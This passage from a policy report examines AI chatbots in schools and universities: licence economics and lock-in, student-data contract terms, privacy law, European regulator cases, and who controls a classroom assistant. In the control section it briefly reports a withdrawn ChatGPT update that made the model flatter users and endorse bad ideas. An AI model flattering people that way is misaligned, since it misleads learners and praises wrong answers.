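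UC's price is awkward for CSU, which defended its renewal largely by comparing OpenAI's price with those of other suppliers. Even if UC's agreement covered only its 300,000 or so students, it would cost about 33 cents a month per student, a fifth of what CSU pays. The two contracts may differ in what they include. UC's runs for a single year, and its low fee may be an opening offer or may leave heavy use to separate charges. CSU can still cite the price to OpenAI, as one paid by another public university in the state, before it decides whether to continue into 2027–28.

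## How a school's tool becomes the one people keep using

A supplier can lose money on every student account and still profit if enough students pay for the product after they leave. Much of the suspicion about contracts like CSU's rests on this possibility. Whether it happens depends on how likely people are to keep using a tool they first used at school, and the best evidence on that comes from other products, including groceries and search engines.

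### From a free account to a paid one

At first, price matters most. A student who has free access to a good chatbot has little reason to look for another, so the school's choice may become the default tool, the one a person uses without having chosen it. Links from course software and single sign-on, which opens many services with one login, make the default easier to reach. Armenian pupils, who have an OpenAI button on the state's platform, can still use a rival, but it takes a few more steps each time.

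A student's account fills up with old chats, uploaded readings and custom assistants. Anyone who moves to another company's product has to leave these behind or rebuild them. Economists call this a switching cost, meaning the money, time, data or skill that a user or institution loses by changing tools.

A student who has learned to ask a precise question and check the answer can do so with any chatbot. Skill with one company's agents, or with the connectors that link a chatbot to a person's other files and apps, is harder to transfer. OpenAI wants more of this kind of use. George Osborne, who heads its work with governments, lists connectors and Codex among his examples of advanced tasks in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026). Such use probably benefits students more than asking simple questions does, but it also ties more of what they know to one product.

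Many of these ties break at graduation, when the university login stops working and the course links disappear. San José State users can't export their chats, so a graduate who opens a personal ChatGPT account starts with an empty one, just as they would with Claude or Gemini. They keep their familiarity with the product, some skills and an opinion of it. CSU's free year after graduation only delays this break. The university, meanwhile, keeps its login system, trained staff and course assistants from year to year, and its switching costs grow. A cheap licence could therefore lock in a university but not its graduates.

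A graduate's employer may choose their next AI tool. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Among people with a paid ChatGPT plan, 79 per cent paid for it themselves, compared with 28 per cent of people with a paid Microsoft Copilot plan. Employers or schools paid for the rest of the Copilot plans. A graduate who joins a firm that has bought Copilot will have it at work, whatever they used at university.

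Copilot's results also suggest that distributing a tool widely does not ensure that people will come to rely on it. Institutions gave many people access to Copilot, and about 35 per cent of the people in Zou's survey had used it in the past month, but only 4 per cent made it their main assistant. Similarly, most CSU students who used ChatGPT kept to their own free accounts.

### What the supplier has to earn back

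A simple formula gives the share of students who must become paying customers for a loss-making licence to pay for itself:

share who must stay = (cost to serve − licence price) × months of study ÷ (monthly margin × months retained)

OpenAI does not publish what an education account costs it, so the numbers here are invented, except for CSU's licence price of $1.60 a month per student. Suppose each student costs $4.00 a month to serve and studies for 48 months. The supplier loses $2.40 a month, or $115.20 over the degree. If a graduate who subscribes brings in $10 a month after the cost of serving them, and stays for 36 months, that makes $360. The supplier then breaks even if 32 per cent of students subscribe after graduating (115.20 divided by 360).

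The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one thing in the example.

| Change to the example | Loss per student | Share who must stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $115.20 | 32% |
| Serving a student costs $2.00 a month | $19.20 | 5% |
| The licence price is $0.18, as at the University of California | $183.36 | 51% |
| Graduates subscribe for 12 months instead of 36 | $115.20 | 96% |
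| Only 47% of licence holders use the product, about the share who had activated accounts at CSU | $13.44 | 4% |
| The company gives students a free year directly, with no licence | $48.00 | 13% |

A supplier gains only from subscribers who would not have paid otherwise, so if a tenth of students would have paid for ChatGPT after university anyway, the supplier in the first row needs 42 per cent of them to subscribe, not 32. That is a high share, given that Zou found that 25 per cent of American ChatGPT users had a plan they paid for themselves. On the invented costs, graduates' subscriptions alone would therefore be unlikely to cover the loss. At the University of California's price, half of all students would have to become subscribers because of the campus licence, which no supplier could expect. OpenAI probably spends much less than $4 per licence, charges separately for heavy use, or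 values the contract for other reasons, such as the chance that employers will buy what their new staff already know.

If an idle account costs nothing to run, the fifth row requires only 4 per cent of licence holders, or about 8 per cent of those who use the product. In that case, low activation may have made the CSU contract cheap for OpenAI to keep.

The last row describes the kind of offer that Google and Microsoft made to students in 2025. It is the better recruiting method in one respect, because the student owns the account and still has the chats and settings when the free year ends. If the plan renews automatically, students who forget to cancel also start paying. A student discount costs the company less than a free year, since the student pays something from the first month, but it will attract fewer people. A campus licence reaches everyone at once, but anyone who wants to keep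 the tool afterwards has to open a new account.

### Google's slides and Google's record

Google has been in schools much longer than the chatbot companies. In January 2026, NBC News published parts of internal Google presentations that had come out in court. *Google's work in schools aims to create a 'pipeline of future users'* (Greenhalgh, 2026) quotes a November 2020 slide about getting children used to Google's products at school in the hope that they would use them as adults: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." In another, undated presentation, Google imagined school administrators moving money from textbooks to YouTube subscriptions.

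Parents made the same accusation in December 2026, when they sued Google over AI in schools. Google replied that its tools are "designed to support classroom learning—not maximize screen time or engagement", according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Google did not address recruitment in that reply, which need not conflict with the slides, because a company can build a good classroom product and also hope that children will stay with it. The slides are evidence that some employees hoped for this in 2020, but not that it worked.

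Chromebooks, the cheap laptops that run Google's software, offer a partial test of whether students stay with the tools their schools chose, because about 80 per cent of American classrooms use them. Futuresource Consulting's *University students in control of computer buying journey* reports that around half of more than 3,000 students surveyed in the United States and Britain bought a different type of device from the one they had used in high school, typically with their own money. That is a high rate of leaving for a supplier that relies on lifelong loyalty. But many school laptops are cheap, and a student may want a more powerful one for university without having anything against Google. The figure also lacks a comparison group, such as students whose schools used Windows, so it cannot show how much the school's choice mattered.

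In the opinion piece *I don't think Googlebooks are just Chromebooks*, Rubin (2026) argues that Googlebooks, Google's AI-centred laptops, are meant to keep the generation that grew up with Chromebooks from moving to Windows. If he is right, familiarity from school was not enough to keep them using Google's laptops.

### An AI tool that arrives with the old software

Schools have found it harder to leave Google than graduates have. In August 2026 Google switched on its Gemini chatbot for many American pupils who use Google Classroom, its software for setting and collecting schoolwork. Schools already had the software, so they didn't have to decide to buy a chatbot. According to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026), Google announced on 3 November, after an outcry, that its AI tools would stay off until a school's administrators turned them on, but that Google Search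 would also be off for pupils unless the school accepted AI.

Google then narrowed the condition. LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026) explained that schools may refuse Gemini and Gemini Notebook, a note-taking tool, and keep Search, but Search will still include AI summaries and a conversational mode. The rule takes effect in January 2027. Google said it had responded to schools' requests for control, and that the school version of Search would guide pupils through problems instead of giving quick answers. Mir's *Google Forcing AI on Students Is BS* (2026), written for the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, described the choice for schools as accepting generative AI or removing Google altogether.

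A school could keep Google Classroom and block only Search, and some schools are looking at other search providers. Los Angeles, the second-largest district in the country, disabled the AI summaries on pupils' devices in November, although Google had said it could not take AI out of its search products. The district's chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, told a school board committee the district was not bound to Google. A district with a large technical staff can do this more easily than a small one that depends on Google's standard settings.

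Parents from eight states are suing for a court order to remove Gemini from Google's education products. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers, accuses Google of using its monopoly in schools to impose its AI and make children lifelong customers. No court has ruled on this claim. According to ABC News, three members of Congress made a narrower argument when they asked for a federal investigation. They said Google was using its dominance in search to get ahead of the many other companies that sell AI tutoring. Adding AI to products a school already depends on is the clearest way lock-in can decide which AI tool its pupils encounter, because the company doesn't have to sell the tool to the school separately.

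### What studies of inertia found

The strongest evidence that early exposure lasts comes from a study of grocery shopping. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2012), by Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow, combined the shopping records of about 38,000 American households with a survey of where their members had lived. Brands differ in popularity from state to state, so the economists could compare migrants' purchases with those of people in their old and new states. Migrants closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the two states' buying habits as soon as they moved. The rest of the gap took more than 20 years to halve.

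This supports the slide's "potentially for life", but loyalty is easier to sustain for groceries than for chatbots. A brand of coffee tastes much the same for decades, while chatbots change every few months, so their users more often have a reason to try a rival that they hear has become much better. The immediate 60 per cent also counts against lifelong loyalty, because most of people's habits changed when the shops around them did, and a first job changes a graduate's surroundings in the same way.

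Search engines are closer to chatbots, because most people use them for free and can switch in a minute. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited 2,354 desktop search users, 96 per cent of whom used Google for most of their searches. A browser extension recorded their searches until two months after the experiment began. The economists randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of three treatments.

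- People in the first treatment group had to choose a default search engine and got help setting it up. Only 1.2 per cent of the Google users chose Microsoft's Bing.
- In the second, most people got an offer of $10 to use the other engine for two weeks, after which they chose again without payment. Some 58 per cent of Google users took the money, and 33 per cent of those kept Bing.
- The third group got $10 to change their default for two days, and then heard nothing more. Among Google users who accepted, 66 per cent were still using Bing after a week and 46 per cent after two months.

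Some people stayed with Bing because they had learned that they liked it, and others because they had not got round to leaving. In the second group, opinions of Bing's quality rose substantially, by 0.6 standard deviations, and two-thirds of those who chose to stay said it was better than they had expected. Of the people in the third group who kept Bing, 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to, while 38 per cent preferred it. Allcott and colleagues estimated that switching took negligible effort but that 34 per cent of users were persistently inattentive.

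Inattention keeps students using a university chatbot only while the licence lasts. When the account closes, graduates must deliberately choose to keep the product and pay for it. The 33 per cent who chose to stay with Bing after a trial are therefore a better guide to graduates than the 46 per cent who stayed when nobody asked them. Even 33 per cent is probably too high, because Bing was free and graduates would have to pay. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share among Google users to 31 per cent for the two weeks, so many of them hardly cared which engine they used. A supplier that recruits such people with a small gift can lose them to a competitor that does the same.

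The experiment also suggests that suppliers gain most when people underrate their product. Trying Bing changed people's minds because they had underrated it, whereas Bing users who tried Google learned little. Most students already know ChatGPT, but fewer know Claude. Zou found that 41 per cent of people who had heard of Claude but did not use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 per cent of its users. That gap was 35 points, against 24 for ChatGPT. The survey cannot show that use created the trust, because people who trust a product are more likely to start using it. But if use did create some of it, Anthropic would gain more new users from a campus licence than OpenAI would from one of the same size.

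### Why chatbots may be harder to lock in

Most CSU students had chosen ChatGPT before the university did, so the licence did not create their loyalty, and they do not count as extra subscribers in the break-even formula. The licence may still help OpenAI keep them. In a late-2025 survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 18 of the 21 people who had switched to Gemini as their main assistant came from ChatGPT, as did 11 of the 14 who had switched to Claude. Because it has the most users to lose, the leading company may seek campus contracts partly to keep rivals out.

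People also use several chatbots. In the same survey, 82.4 per cent of active users had used at least two in the past six months. The survey went out mainly through technology forums, and its 388 respondents included many programmers, so the figure is too high for ordinary students. Zou, with a broader sample, found that four in five had tried a second assistant but only about 43 per cent used different main assistants for different kinds of task. So most people try several assistants but settle on one. ChatGPT led Gemini by only 8 points in past-month use but by 33 points as people's main assistant. A company loses little when people who mainly use its chatbot occasionally use another, particularly if they pay for only one.

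Awan and colleagues call switching costs negligible, because a user can open another browser tab. They asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by a quarter. Twenty per cent said they would move to a competitor, another 15 per cent said they would stop using AI tools, and about 44 per cent said they would keep their plan. People often say they will leave and then do not, so the real losses might well be smaller. Zou's survey asked respondents to rate habit as a reason for their choice of tool. People who mainly used Claude gave it the lowest average rating, which was still 3.3 out of 5. This fits the search experiment, in which people stayed because of habit rather than switching costs.

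Memory could make switching harder. Chatbots can now store facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations, and a person who moves to another company's chatbot loses this. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a theoretical paper, predicts that stored memory will concentrate the market, though less so where people have strong rights to take their data with them. *The Memory Wars* (2025) claims that leaving will feel "like a cognitive amputation". Neither paper measures whether people with long histories switch less often. When Awan and colleagues asked users in late 2025 what they most wanted, better long-term memory came second, with 19 of 159 answers, so memory was then more often a complaint than a reason to stay.

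A chatbot with four years of memory about a student would be hard to leave, but if that memory is in a university account that closes at graduation, the student loses it. A supplier could let graduates move it into a personal account with the same company. This would help graduates and give the supplier an advantage over its competitors, which the campus licence does not now provide.

These objections are weaker for children. A twelve-year-old who gets a chatbot from a state school may never have chosen one, and first tools seem to matter. In Awan and colleagues' survey, people who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had started with another chatbot rated it 2.82. Part of the gap may reflect tastes that already differed between the two groups. El Salvador could provide a better test. xAI plans to bring Grok to more than a million pupils there, and Grok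 is the main assistant of under 2 per cent of American users in Zou's survey. If many of those pupils still use Grok as adults, and people in neighbouring countries do not, the school programme will be the most likely reason. Continued use of ChatGPT by Cal State students could not be attributed to the university in the same way, because many of them might have chosen ChatGPT anyway.

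## What companies may do with student data

Four years of chats tie a student to an assistant and give its supplier a record of what the student read, wrote and failed to understand. An education licence limits what the supplier may do with that record. OpenAI's January 2025 contract with CSU is detailed enough to show how a message is handled from the time a student types it until it is deleted. CSU renewed the agreement in 2026 and may have changed some clauses, but its campuses still describe the same ban on using student data to train models.

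### One message under the California contract

Suppose a first-year student at CSU pastes an essay into ChatGPT Edu, mentions that she wrote it while ill, and asks for comments. The contract calls everything she typed "input" and the chatbot's reply "output". Together they make up customer content, and the customer is the university's board of trustees. As between the university and OpenAI, the university keeps its rights in the input and owns the output. The contract leaves open whether the essay belongs to the university or the student. Under the contract, only CSU can sue if OpenAI breaks its promises, so the student cannot.

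OpenAI encrypts the message and agrees to store it in the United States "to the extent possible". It may keep the conversation for as long as the contract lasts, unless California State University sets a shorter period, an option the university lists as a feature of the product. A remark made in 2025 about an illness could therefore still be on file in 2029.

At OpenAI, only employees whose work supports the service can access the system that holds the message, and the company logs requests to see stored data. It may also monitor accounts for abuse. Companies that OpenAI hires to run parts of the service must accept comparable rules. If a court or the police demand the message, OpenAI must tell CSU first, unless the law forbids it, so that CSU can object.

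The university could probably obtain the message too. California State University promises not to monitor individual conversations and to collect only basic statistics on use, but this is a policy rather than a technical barrier. The contract obliges OpenAI to help CSU preserve and collect data for lawsuits, so a student in a legal dispute with her university can't assume that it won't be able to get her chats.

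OpenAI may use a student's message to provide the service, comply with the law and enforce its own policies. It may not use the message to train its own or anyone else's AI models. It may use the message to develop or improve its services only if California State University (CSU) explicitly agrees, and the university can agree without asking the student.

The contract also restricts CSU, which owns the chatbot's answers but may not use them to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. It may use them to customise OpenAI's models, or to build models that mainly sort and classify data, as long as it doesn't distribute the models it builds. A computer science department that trained its own tutor on two years of good ChatGPT explanations would probably break the contract. This makes it harder for CSU to switch from ChatGPT, because it can't use the answers it has paid for to build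 a replacement.

When the contract ends, OpenAI must delete all customer content within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep some or CSU has agreed otherwise in writing. SJSU describes what happens to users' data after 2029 as undefined. If nobody settles the question, this clause will apply and OpenAI will delete the chats.

The student would need the university's help to get her work out before then. One clause requires OpenAI to act promptly when a user asks it to provide, transfer or delete personal information. But under the data annex, which prevails over the main contract, OpenAI may not answer such a request without CSU's written authorisation. San José State tells its students that they cannot move data out.

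### The exception for de-identified data

The data annex, a standard OpenAI document from February 2024, also lets OpenAI continue using information derived from CSU's personal data "to improve OpenAI's systems and services" once it has de-identified that information (removed names and other identifying details) or aggregated it (combined many people's records into totals). The result must no longer legally count as personal data, and it must not identify CSU. This permission is part of the clause on deletion, so OpenAI can keep the derived information after the chats are deleted.

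OpenAI could, for example, track how many students asked for essay help, how often they rephrased a question after a poor answer, and which features they never opened. It could use the results to improve weak explanations of statistics or to decide which features to charge for. It could not keep a student's essay under the student's name, publish a figure that identified CSU, or try to work out who wrote an anonymous text, except to test whether its de-identification works.

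It is less clear whether OpenAI could take the student's name off the essay and train a model on the rest. The main contract bans training on customer content and makes no exception for text without names. But the annex prevails where the two conflict, and its permission to improve services could be read to cover training. The more natural reading is that they do not conflict, because OpenAI can improve its services without training on essays. Even if the annex does allow training, essays are hard to make anonymous. One that mentions an illness, a home town and a sister's job may identify the student without naming her, and it would then still be personal data. CSU could settle the question by adding a sentence to the annex.

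Campus guidance leaves out this exception. San José State tells students that OpenAI does not use their interactions to train its models "or improve their services". This is true of the chats themselves, but not of the statistics that OpenAI may derive from them.

### Accounts outside the contract

These rules apply only when the student signs in through the university. For CSU's accounts, the contract cancels the click-through terms that ordinary users accept. Those terms govern personal ChatGPT accounts and let OpenAI train on conversations unless the user switches this off. Since most CSU students who use ChatGPT do so through their own accounts, the ban on training probably covers a minority of what they type into it. Personal accounts do have one privacy advantage, since students can decide for themselves whether to allow training.

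OpenAI also offers students a consumer plan, ChatGPT Plus, that competes with its own better-protected product. *Issue 5* (2026), an OpenAI newsletter for educators, advertised free Plus for college students in September. An OpenAI help page lists a student data privacy agreement among the advantages of ChatGPT for Teachers over Plus. A student who takes the free offer gets a better product than the limited version CSU first bought, but with weaker data terms.

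According to California State University, people who already had a ChatGPT account under a CSU email address would see a prompt to move their existing content into the university's version. Anyone who accepted placed their private conversations, perhaps from long before the licence, under a contract in which the university is the customer.

### American law and the shared agreements

In the United States, the main law on school records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). A school normally needs a parent's consent to disclose a pupil's records, or the student's own consent once they turn 18 or enter higher education. The law makes an exception for a "school official", which can be an outside contractor that does work the school would otherwise give to employees. The school must directly control how the contractor uses the records. The government can withdraw federal money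 from a school that breaks the rules, but students cannot sue under FERPA.

The *Student Data Privacy Agreement* that OpenAI (2025) offers to schools puts the company in this role. Student data remains the school's property. OpenAI may not sell it, use it for targeted advertising, or build a profile of a student except to provide the service. Parents and adult students can see and correct records through the school, and OpenAI must answer the school within 45 days. If a school asks, OpenAI must move a student's work from a ChatGPT Edu account to the student's own account, or provide a way to do so. The CSU contract has no clause as specific as this one.

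Some of the agreement's definitions favour the supplier. "Student Data" leaves out de-identified data and "anonymous usage data", so the duty to dispose of data at the end of the contract does not cover them. The definition of targeted advertising excludes advertisements based only on what the student is doing at that moment. OpenAI may also use student data to recommend products to teachers.

A separate law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. It matters most where primary schools use an AI assistant. OpenAI's agreement requires a parent's consent before anyone under 18 uses the service, but the school has to obtain it.

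States have their own student-privacy laws, and a small district can rarely afford to negotiate a contract that meets them. The Access 4 Learning Community's *National Data Privacy Agreement v2* (2025) is a model contract meant to address this problem. The non-profit's members include schools, states, education ministries and software suppliers, and its privacy consortium maintains the text. OpenAI's agreement for 16 states, including New York, Texas, Illinois and Washington, is based on this model.

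The 16-state agreement covers ChatGPT for Teachers, which pupils may not use, but their information can still reach OpenAI through their teachers. Nearly half of the time-saving messages that OpenAI counted in 2026 concerned report cards and progress reports. A teacher who wants a useful draft has good reason to include the pupil's marks and difficulties, and perhaps the pupil's name. Parents who know that the school has not given their child an account may not realise that OpenAI can still receive the child's information.

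The American Federation of Teachers, a union with nearly 1.9 million members, has tried to get stricter terms from all the suppliers at once. Microsoft was the first to sign its privacy standard, in September 2026. The 30-page agreement is legally binding (Education Week, 2026). Microsoft may not train on student or educator data, apart from a narrow exception for data that could help protect students, or use the data for product development (Gecker, 2026, *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*). Outside auditors check compliance. Anthropic followed in November (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*). OpenAI was still negotiating in September, and Google had not said whether it would offer similar protection.

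The other party to these agreements is the union's National Academy for AI Instruction, which Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI helped to fund. Its *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) defines student data much more broadly than OpenAI does. The standard lists prompts, behavioural patterns, device identifiers, metadata and a chatbot's stored memories, and tells suppliers to treat doubtful cases as student data. But the information must still relate to an identifiable student, so the two definitions may differ little on truly anonymous statistics.

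The products the standard leaves out could matter more. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *National AI Safety & Privacy Standard MOA* (2026), the text of its agreement with Microsoft, excludes general-purpose office, search and communication software, even when schools license it. An AI assistant built into office software might therefore fall outside the standard. Josh Golin, who runs the online safety group Fairplay, told Gecker he worried that schools would take good privacy terms as a reason to use a tool.

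### Google in Danish schools

Disputes over using pupils' data to improve products predate chatbots. In December 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about Chromebooks, which Google sold to schools with Chrome Sync switched on. According to *Google Accused of Mining Children's Data Using School-Issued Laptops* (Leswing, 2015), the group argued that this feature let Google store pupils' browsing histories, search terms and saved passwords and mine them for purposes other than advertising. Google replied that its tools complied with the law and with its promises. The Future of Privacy Forum, which had helped create the industry's privacy pledge, found no merit in the complaint because schools, parents and pupils could all change the setting. Google nevertheless told the Foundation that it planned to stop sharing Sync data with its other services.

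A similar dispute in Denmark began in 2019, when a father in the municipality of Helsingør complained after his child's school had set up a YouTube account for the child, according to the Danish news service DK Nyt (2024). On 14 July 2022 Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority, banned Helsingør's schools from using Chromebooks and Google's Workspace for Education. It gave the municipality until 3 August to stop and to delete the data it had already transferred, according to a legal analysis of the case (Corrales Compagnucci, 2024).

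The authority upheld the ban in August and suspended it in September. It instead ordered the municipality to map where pupils' data went, and by late October it had given 52 other municipalities the same orders. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data and must have a legal basis for each use. A "processor" only handles data on the controller's instructions. The mapping showed that Google was the municipalities' processor for pupils' personal data in Workspace, but the controller of the data it collected through the Chrome browser and the laptop's operating system.

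The main decision came on 30 January 2024 from Denmark's data protection authority (Datatilsynet, 2024). It found that Danish school law allowed municipalities to pass pupils' data to Google to deliver the services, keep them secure and reliable, and meet legal duties. The law did not clearly allow them to pass on the data for Google to maintain and improve its products, measure the performance of its browser and operating system, or develop new features for them. The authority gave the municipalities until 1 August to comply. They could stop sending the data, Google could stop using it for those purposes, or parliament could pass a clearer law. Any country whose rules lag behind its plans could also change its law, as Estonia has done for its own school programme.

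In June 2024 Google agreed to give up the disputed uses, and the authority accepted the solution. Questions remained about the companies outside the EU that Google hires to process data. The authority issued its final decision on 29 January 2026, summarised by Goldschmieding (2026) in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*. It expressed serious criticism of 51 municipalities for how they had handled these subcontractors, and warned them that they would probably break the law if they left the wrong settings on. It added that the municipalities could have avoided the affair by assessing the product before they bought it.

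The Danish authority addressed its orders to the municipalities, not Google, because they had chosen the product and were responsible for the pupils' data. The EDPB's *Icelandic SA* records that Iceland's regulator likewise fined a municipality, Kópavogur, €19,907 over the same software. The Danish orders still changed what Google did. The municipalities probably had more influence together than Helsingør had alone, because they negotiated through their national association and Google stood to lose them all.

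The decision is also relevant to AI agreements, because a supplier that wanted to improve its chatbot with chats from identifiable Danish pupils would face the same objection that Google did. OpenAI's promise to CSU not to use customer content for improvement would resolve that objection. The exception in the annex would be lawful only if the data were truly anonymous, since the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data.

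### Microsoft's cookies in Austria

The Austrian case began when a father asked what data Microsoft held on his child, who used Microsoft 365 Education at school. Microsoft referred him to the school, which could tell him very little because it had no access to the data. In June 2024 the privacy group noyb filed two complaints with Austria's data protection authority.

In October 2025 Austria's data protection authority found that Microsoft had violated a pupil's right of access. It held Microsoft, the education ministry and the school jointly responsible, according to CyberInsider. Microsoft also had to explain what it meant by using pupils' data for "business modeling", according to Privacy International's *Austria finds Microsoft 'illegally' tracked students*.

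The second decision, dated 21 January 2026, concerned tracking cookies that Microsoft had placed on the pupil's device without consent. According to noyb (2026), Microsoft's documentation describes these cookies as analysing user behaviour and serving advertising. The authority gave the company four weeks to stop. It also rejected Microsoft's argument that its Irish subsidiary was in charge, and held that the American parent made the decisions. A Microsoft spokesperson told AFP that the company was reviewing the decision.

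The order formally protects one pupil, though other schools use the same software. The school and the ministry both told the authority that they had not known about the cookies. A school cannot direct software if it cannot see what the software does, whatever the contract requires. This weakens any arrangement that relies on a school to control its supplier, including the American "school official" rule. In both European cases the authorities acted because a parent had complained, whereas a CSU student has no claim under the contract and cannot sue under FERPA.

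### Training, profiling and breaches

Parents and teachers who object to a chatbot's handling of data often worry that the company will train its models on pupils' work, that it will build profiles of pupils, or that someone will steal the records. The terms address some of these risks more than others.

Education licences protect students most strongly against having their data used to train AI models. The CSU contract bans this, and OpenAI would risk losing business from both schools and companies if it were caught breaking such a promise. But CSU would find a breach hard to detect, because the independent audits that OpenAI must share examine its security and need not cover what goes into its training data. The larger problem is that most students use ChatGPT through personal accounts, which these contracts don't cover. A single essay adds little to a model already trained on a vast amount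 of text, but a long tutoring session that records where a learner went wrong and which explanation worked is likely to be more valuable for training. Students now produce these sessions in large numbers.

The terms on profiling are good but harder to apply. The CSU contract bans OpenAI from selling personal data or using it for its own commercial purposes. Where California's consumer privacy law applies, OpenAI also may not combine a student's university data with data about her from elsewhere, such as her personal account. But a useful tutor has to remember what its pupil finds difficult, and both the contract and the *Student Data Privacy Agreement* allow OpenAI to use data in this way to provide the service. This creates a profile, and the pupil depends on the supplier to use it only for that purpose. The profile may also contain more than schoolwork. The CSU annex states that OpenAI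 does not expect sensitive data unless a user includes it "unexpectedly", but CSU should expect it, because Gecker reported that students turn to chatbots for emotional support and personal advice. The Austrian case gives reason to doubt that a school would notice if a supplier broke its terms.

Clauses on data breaches mostly determine who must act and who pays. OpenAI has to report unauthorised disclosure to CSU within 72 hours of learning of it. The *Student Data Privacy Agreement* requires notice "without undue delay" but sets no number of hours. OpenAI must also reimburse CSU for the investigation, for notifying the people affected, and for a year of credit monitoring if the data could be used for identity theft. It must carry at least $10 million in breach insurance, or about $20 for each of the 500,000 licences in the first contract.

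These remedies work better for stolen bank details and identity numbers than for stolen conversations. Credit monitoring does not help a student whose messages about an illness become public. The most effective protection is to keep less data. CSU can ask OpenAI to delete data at any time or set a shorter retention period, but students would then lose old notes sooner.

### What usage data teaches a supplier

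Even if OpenAI never trains a model on a pupil's words, it learns a good deal from how schools use its product. For example, it has sorted teachers' messages by subject and counted them. OpenAI describes this analysis as "privacy-preserving", and the published totals identify nobody. But because the messages were sorted by subject, usage data can include facts about what people wrote as well as when they logged in.

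The totals have commercial value because they show a supplier which tasks teachers most want to hand over, and therefore which features to build. OpenAI now offers a plugin for schoolteachers that helps with lesson planning and adapting materials, two of the uses it highlights. Figures on heavy and light use can also help a supplier decide where to set message limits and what to charge for advanced models. Published totals help it persuade the next district or ministry, because a supplier that has never worked in schools has no comparable figures to offer.

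Students benefit when a supplier uses what it learns from their data to fix poor explanations, and the risk to each student is small if the data is truly anonymous. But the supplier may end up knowing more about the students than their institution does. CSU has promised to collect only basic usage statistics, while OpenAI may analyse de-identified data from every CSU account. By the next contract renewal, OpenAI could therefore know more than the university about how CSU students study and which features they would miss.

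## Who decides how a classroom assistant behaves

Privacy terms limit what a supplier may do with a pupil's words, but they don't determine how the chatbot answers her. If she asks it to write her homework, the reply depends on choices by the supplier, whoever commissioned the school's version and her teacher. Estonia has used its share of this control more deliberately than most countries that have signed with an AI company. El Salvador plans to give Grok to far more pupils but has said much less publicly about who will control it.

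### Four layers of control

A chatbot starts as a model that the supplier trains first to predict enormous amounts of text, then to give the kinds of answers the supplier wants. This training determines most of the assistant's knowledge, how well it writes Estonian or Spanish, and how it tends to answer a disputed question when nobody has instructed it.

The supplier then adds system instructions, the hidden text that tells a chatbot how to behave, along with usage rules and filters that block some requests. A customer such as a ministry can usually add its own instructions and turn features on or off. Teachers decide which tasks pupils do with the assistant.

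| Layer | Who sets it | What it affects | What a ministry can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Supplier | Knowledge, command of the language, manner, default opinions | Test it, choose another, ask for changes |
| Supplier's instructions and usage rules | Supplier | What the assistant refuses, how it treats minors | Negotiate before signing |
| Customer's settings | Ministry, foundation or school | Teaching style, language, length of answers, features | Write and rewrite them |
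| Classroom use | Teachers and pupils | Which tasks, how often, whether at all | Train teachers and issue guidance |

OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's rules above the instructions of organisations that build on the models, and those instructions above users' requests. A ministry can therefore tell the assistant not to write essays for pupils, but it can't override OpenAI's rules. Pupils should not be able to override the ministry's instruction, though determined ones sometimes can.

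The supplier can also change its own layers during a contract. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse bad ideas. A tutor with that fault would praise wrong answers, and a school could do little except complain or stop using it. Some changes are welcome, but OpenAI still decides what a teenager's chatbot should be like. Since August 2026 it has automatically moved anyone its system judges to be under 18 into a version with stronger protections, as it explained in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

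A university that runs a DeepSeek model on its own servers has more control because it writes the instructions itself and can keep using the same version for years.

Teachers may affect how pupils use AI as much as the software does. In the ThinkYoung poll of European pupils, 36 per cent of those without a teacher's guidance had AI do assignments for them, compared with 18 per cent of those with guidance, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*. Schools that give guidance probably differ in other ways too, so guidance may not explain the whole gap.

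### Estonia's AI Leap

AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian) takes its name from Tiger Leap, the 1990s programme that put computers and internet access into Estonian schools. In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it would supply ChatGPT Edu, technical support and access to its API, which lets other software use its models (OpenAI, 2025). Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), from the EU's education information network, credits the initiative to the president's digital advisory board, the education ministry and technology entrepreneurs, including founders of Skype and Wise. It also records early negotiations with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

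Estonian pupils started using AI before their schools did. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports that in early 2024, 90 per cent of upper secondary students in one study had used AI for learning. Ten months later, 47 per cent of teachers in the same study had never used it in their work. Education minister Kristina Kallas later told The Wall Street Journal that "not doing anything, that's the worst option". Her argument justifies acting, but a government could also have trained teachers without buying anything.

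A foundation directed by Ivo Visak runs the programme. The pilot year's budget is €4 million, half from the ministry and half from private donors, according to a case study that Apolitical, a network for public servants, wrote with the help of AI. The donors named in the study are Telia, Skaala and the Smart Future Fond, none of which supplies the chatbots. The budget is about €160 per person for roughly 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, and it pays for more than software.

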